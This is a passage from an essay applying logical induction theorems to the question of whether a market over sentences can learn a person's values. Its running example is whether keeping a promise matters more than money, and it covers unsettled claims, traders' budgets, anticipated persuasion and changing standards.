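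For a single sentence like V, the theorems guarantee only that the price eventually approaches $1 or $0. The stronger guarantees apply to an infinite series of sentences V₁, V₂, V₃, ..., where Vₙ is the same claim about the nth promise and a fast program can write the series. If every verdict in the series favours keeping the promise, the price of Vₙ on day n approaches $1, even if the nth verdict comes much later than day n. If 70% of the verdicts favour keeping the promise, and no rule available to traders predicts which ones, that price approaches 70 cents.

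The calibration results require that every claim in the series is eventually judged. If people judge only the easy cases, these theorems don't apply to the hard ones. The average error converges to zero if the verdict on each case chosen for checking arrives before the next such case comes up, so somebody has to keep judging forever. The error is measured against the verdicts, so if the judge always prefers the money, a well-calibrated market will learn to predict that, and its prices will be correct by the standard the theorems use.

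Verdicts also have to be final. A deductive process never takes back a sentence, so if the person decides for V in March and against it in June, the released sentences contradict each other and every market passes the test. Releasing "in March, the person judged that V" instead of V lets the person change their mind without contradiction, but then no release settles V. This choice follows from the definition of a deductive process, though the 2016 paper doesn't discuss it. The position Demski describes in *Radical Probabilism* favours releasing dated judgments, since it drops the assumption that people become certain of what they observe. The calibration guarantees then apply only to predictions of what people will say, and no longer to V itself.

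### When nothing settles V

Kosoy, in a review of *An Orthodox Case Against Utility Functions*, agrees that Demski's approach is interesting but finds that the post doesn't make its case. A complete theory would specify the language in which an agent states its values and how observations change them, and would prove that the result has useful properties. Logical induction provides some useful properties. The theorems and conditions in the table come from Garrabrant and colleagues, and the last column applies them to claims about promises. All the theorems assume that the formal theory is consistent.

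| Theorem | Condition | Result for values |
|---|---|---|
| Convergence | No further condition | The price of V settles |
| Coherence in the limit | No further condition | The settled prices of V and related claims obey the laws of probability |
| Non-dogmatism | The theory neither proves nor refutes V | V settles above $0 and below $1 |
| Exclusive alternatives | A fast program writes a series of groups of claims, and the theory proves that exactly one claim in each group is true | The nth group's prices on day n add up to about $1, even if no verdict ever comes |
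| Preemptive learning | A fast program writes the series | Early prices anticipate the market's own later prices |
| Self-trust | A fast program writes the series, and the theory can describe the market | A high later price counts as evidence for the claim today |
| Provability induction | A fast program writes the series, and the theory proves every claim in it | The day-n price of the nth claim approaches $1 |
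| Unbiasedness | A fast program writes the series, and the theory proves or refutes every claim in it | The average error keeps returning to zero, and converges to zero if feedback is timely |

Only the last two rows compare prices with the truth of the claims, and neither applies if V and the similar claims are never settled. Preemptive learning and self-trust still apply, but they compare the market's prices only with its own later prices. In *An Orthodox Case*, Demski accepts that logical induction doesn't guarantee correct beliefs about propositions that no program can settle, such as whether someone will ever stop procrastinating.

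This is because traders have few ways to make money on a claim that is never settled. They can exploit prices that contradict each other, as the consistency trader does, predict how a price will move, or buy shares of V when it becomes extremely cheap, which keeps its price from settling at zero. But no trader gains from having been right about promises. Two logical inductors with the same axioms can therefore settle permanently on different prices for V, as they can for any independent sentence.

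Open-mindedness extends to whole moral theories. Suppose a program can list the principles of a theory on which promises must always be kept, and the market's axioms don't contradict them. Even if there are infinitely many principles, the limiting probability that all of them are true is above zero. The same holds for a theory on which promises count for nothing, so the result doesn't favour either theory.

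None of these guarantees covers the Friday when the person has to decide, because a logical inductor can give V any price on any finite number of days.

### What would the shares pay on?

One might object that shares of V make no sense unless there is a fact about whether the promise matters more. A commenter raised a similar objection to *We don't know our own values but reward bridges the is-ought*. The reply was that brains model the world *as though* there were a thing called "our values" and try to learn about it as they learn about anything else, which doesn't imply that there is such a thing.

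Logical induction gives this reply some support, because its definition of exploitation doesn't require payouts. Someone who sells one share each of V and not-V at the day-2 prices is sure to keep 20 cents, even if nobody finds out which sentence is true, because exactly one of them is true in every plausible world. The prices therefore still serve to keep the person's judgements consistent with one another, even if no fact ever settles V.

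But this justifies the trading, not calling it learning. A novelist who keeps a character's age consistent across chapters isn't discovering the character's real age. Likewise, if there is no fact about V, a price that settles at 60 cents doesn't show that anyone has discovered anything. If there is a fact but nobody can ever establish it, the market can't establish it either.

### Does the starting money decide the outcome?

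In the example, the prices approach 60 and 40 cents because the promise trader and the money trader have equal weight. V would approach 65 cents if the promise trader's orders were three times as large, and 55 cents if the money trader's were. In an endless series of claims that all get verdicts, such differences eventually stop mattering, because traders who keep losing run out of money. But if a claim never gets a verdict, nothing that happens later shows which weighting was right.

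LIA's budgets make the result more arbitrary. A share of V bought for 60 cents may be worthless in some plausible world, so an account with a $1 budget can buy only one and two-thirds shares before Budgeter closes it. A $1 account that buys not-V at 40 cents can buy two and a half shares. At these prices, the two traders buy the same number of shares each day. If they start with the same set of accounts, the promise trader's $1 account closes first, and the price of V drops to about 57 cents.

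At the lower price, the promise trader buys more shares a day and uses up its larger accounts faster. If there were no other traders, the price would drift toward the money trader's 50 cents, even though no trader had learned anything about promises. Some traders in LIA's full list would foresee the drift and sell V early, so the price would fall sooner. A trader can protect its account by never holding more than one share, but once it has that share, it can't push the price up further. These calculations follow from the 2016 algorithm, and another logical inductor might treat its traders differently.

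The best reply is that the standard theory has the same problem. A Bayesian's starting probabilities also determine the answer to a question on which no evidence ever arrives, and expected utility theory takes the utility function as given. The market at least makes opinions about promises fit with opinions about friendship, money and the cousin's plans, and some of those do get settled. Still, anyone building such a system has to choose the weights, and the theorems don't help with that choice.

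### Persuasion that the market can see coming

Suppose there is a one-half chance that a recruiter will call before day 50 and talk the person out of caring about promises. V will cost 10 cents on day 50 if the recruiter calls and 60 cents otherwise, so its expected price that day is 35 cents. If V costs 60 cents today, a trader can sell it and buy it back on day 50 for 25 cents less, on average. In an endless series of similar cases, such traders push today's price down to about 35 cents. The market therefore loses some of its confidence in V before any call.

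It also doesn't help if the market will know about the call. Garrabrant and colleagues prove a conditional version of the rule about expected later prices, in which a formula based on the later day's prices can weight the cases. The formula can pick out the cases in which the market is nearly certain on day 50 that the recruiter called. The later price in those cases is 10 cents, so today's market must give V a probability of about 10% conditional on them. The market treats the recruiter's success as it would treat a good argument. The 2016 paper doesn't apply the theorem to manipulation, but the theorem's conditions don't depend on why a price changes.

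The theorems would not, however, cover prices that the recruiter typed in after breaking into the computer, because they concern only the prices that the market's program computes from the sentences released to it. The market also corrects persuasion that wears off. If V's price usually returns to 60 cents within a week of a call, traders can buy V at 10 cents and sell it at 60, and their orders will remove the dip. This trading does not correct lasting changes, which are the ones people have most reason to fear.

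One could try to protect the person by running a second market that never receives the recruiter's messages and using its price for V. Both markets are programs, so the first can estimate the second's prices. But self-trust applies only to a market's own later prices, so someone has to decide that the first market should follow the second's. Someone also has to decide which messages count as manipulation and which as advice, which is itself a question about values, much like V.

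### Learning about values and changing them

A falling price doesn't show whether the person has learned something or has come to care about different things. V falls to 30 cents when the person learns that the cousin has offered to help. It could fall by the same amount because they noticed that they had broken similar promises without regret, or because a month in a new job made them care more about money.

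The market can distinguish a discovery about V from a change in standards if it prices two sentences: "V is true by the standards I held on Monday" and "V is true by the standards I hold on Friday". Suppose both cost 60 cents on Monday. If both have fallen to 30 cents by Friday, the prices represent a discovery. If only the second has fallen to 30, they represent a change in standards.

But the theorems don't guarantee that the market's prices will distinguish these cases correctly. Unless something settles what Monday's standards implied, the first sentence is as open as V was, and its price may follow the second sentence's because the traders who now have money hold Friday's views. Records of what the person said and did on Monday would help, because predictions of those can be right or wrong. But they are evidence about Monday's standards only if the market's axioms or feedback connect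 a person's behaviour with their standards.

### Does the promise have exactly one value?

Demski's proposal replaces the utility function with a logically uncertain variable. The definition of such a variable requires the theory to prove that it has exactly one value, but neither arithmetic nor physics proves that there is exactly one value for how much a promise matters.

Yes-or-no claims easily meet the requirement, because the variable that equals 1 if V is true and 0 if V is false has exactly one value in any theory that uses classical logic, even if nobody can find out which. One can then build an amount from such claims. For example, one can count how many of five claims are true, namely that the promise matters more than $100, $200, $300, $400 and $500. If these claims are priced at 90, 80, 60, 40 and 30 cents, then once the market's prices reflect how the count is defined, its expected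 value is about three. The theory can prove that the count is a single number but not that the claims are in order, so unless someone adds axioms to exclude it, a plausible world might make the promise matter more than $500 but not more than $100.

The other option is to add an axiom that the promise has exactly one value in dollars. The results about expected values then apply, as long as the axiom doesn't contradict the rest of the theory. Garrabrant and colleagues state these results for variables between 0 and 1 and say they extend to any variable with known bounds, so they don't cover a utility that can grow without limit.

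Adopting an axiom of this kind means taking a side in a dispute about values, because some people think that promises and money can't be measured on one scale. On their view V could still be true, but not-V wouldn't mean that the money matters more, because neither might matter more than the other. The market could then price V at 60 cents, "the money matters more" at 30 and "neither matters more" at 10, and no trader could make a sure profit from the first two prices adding up to less than a dollar.
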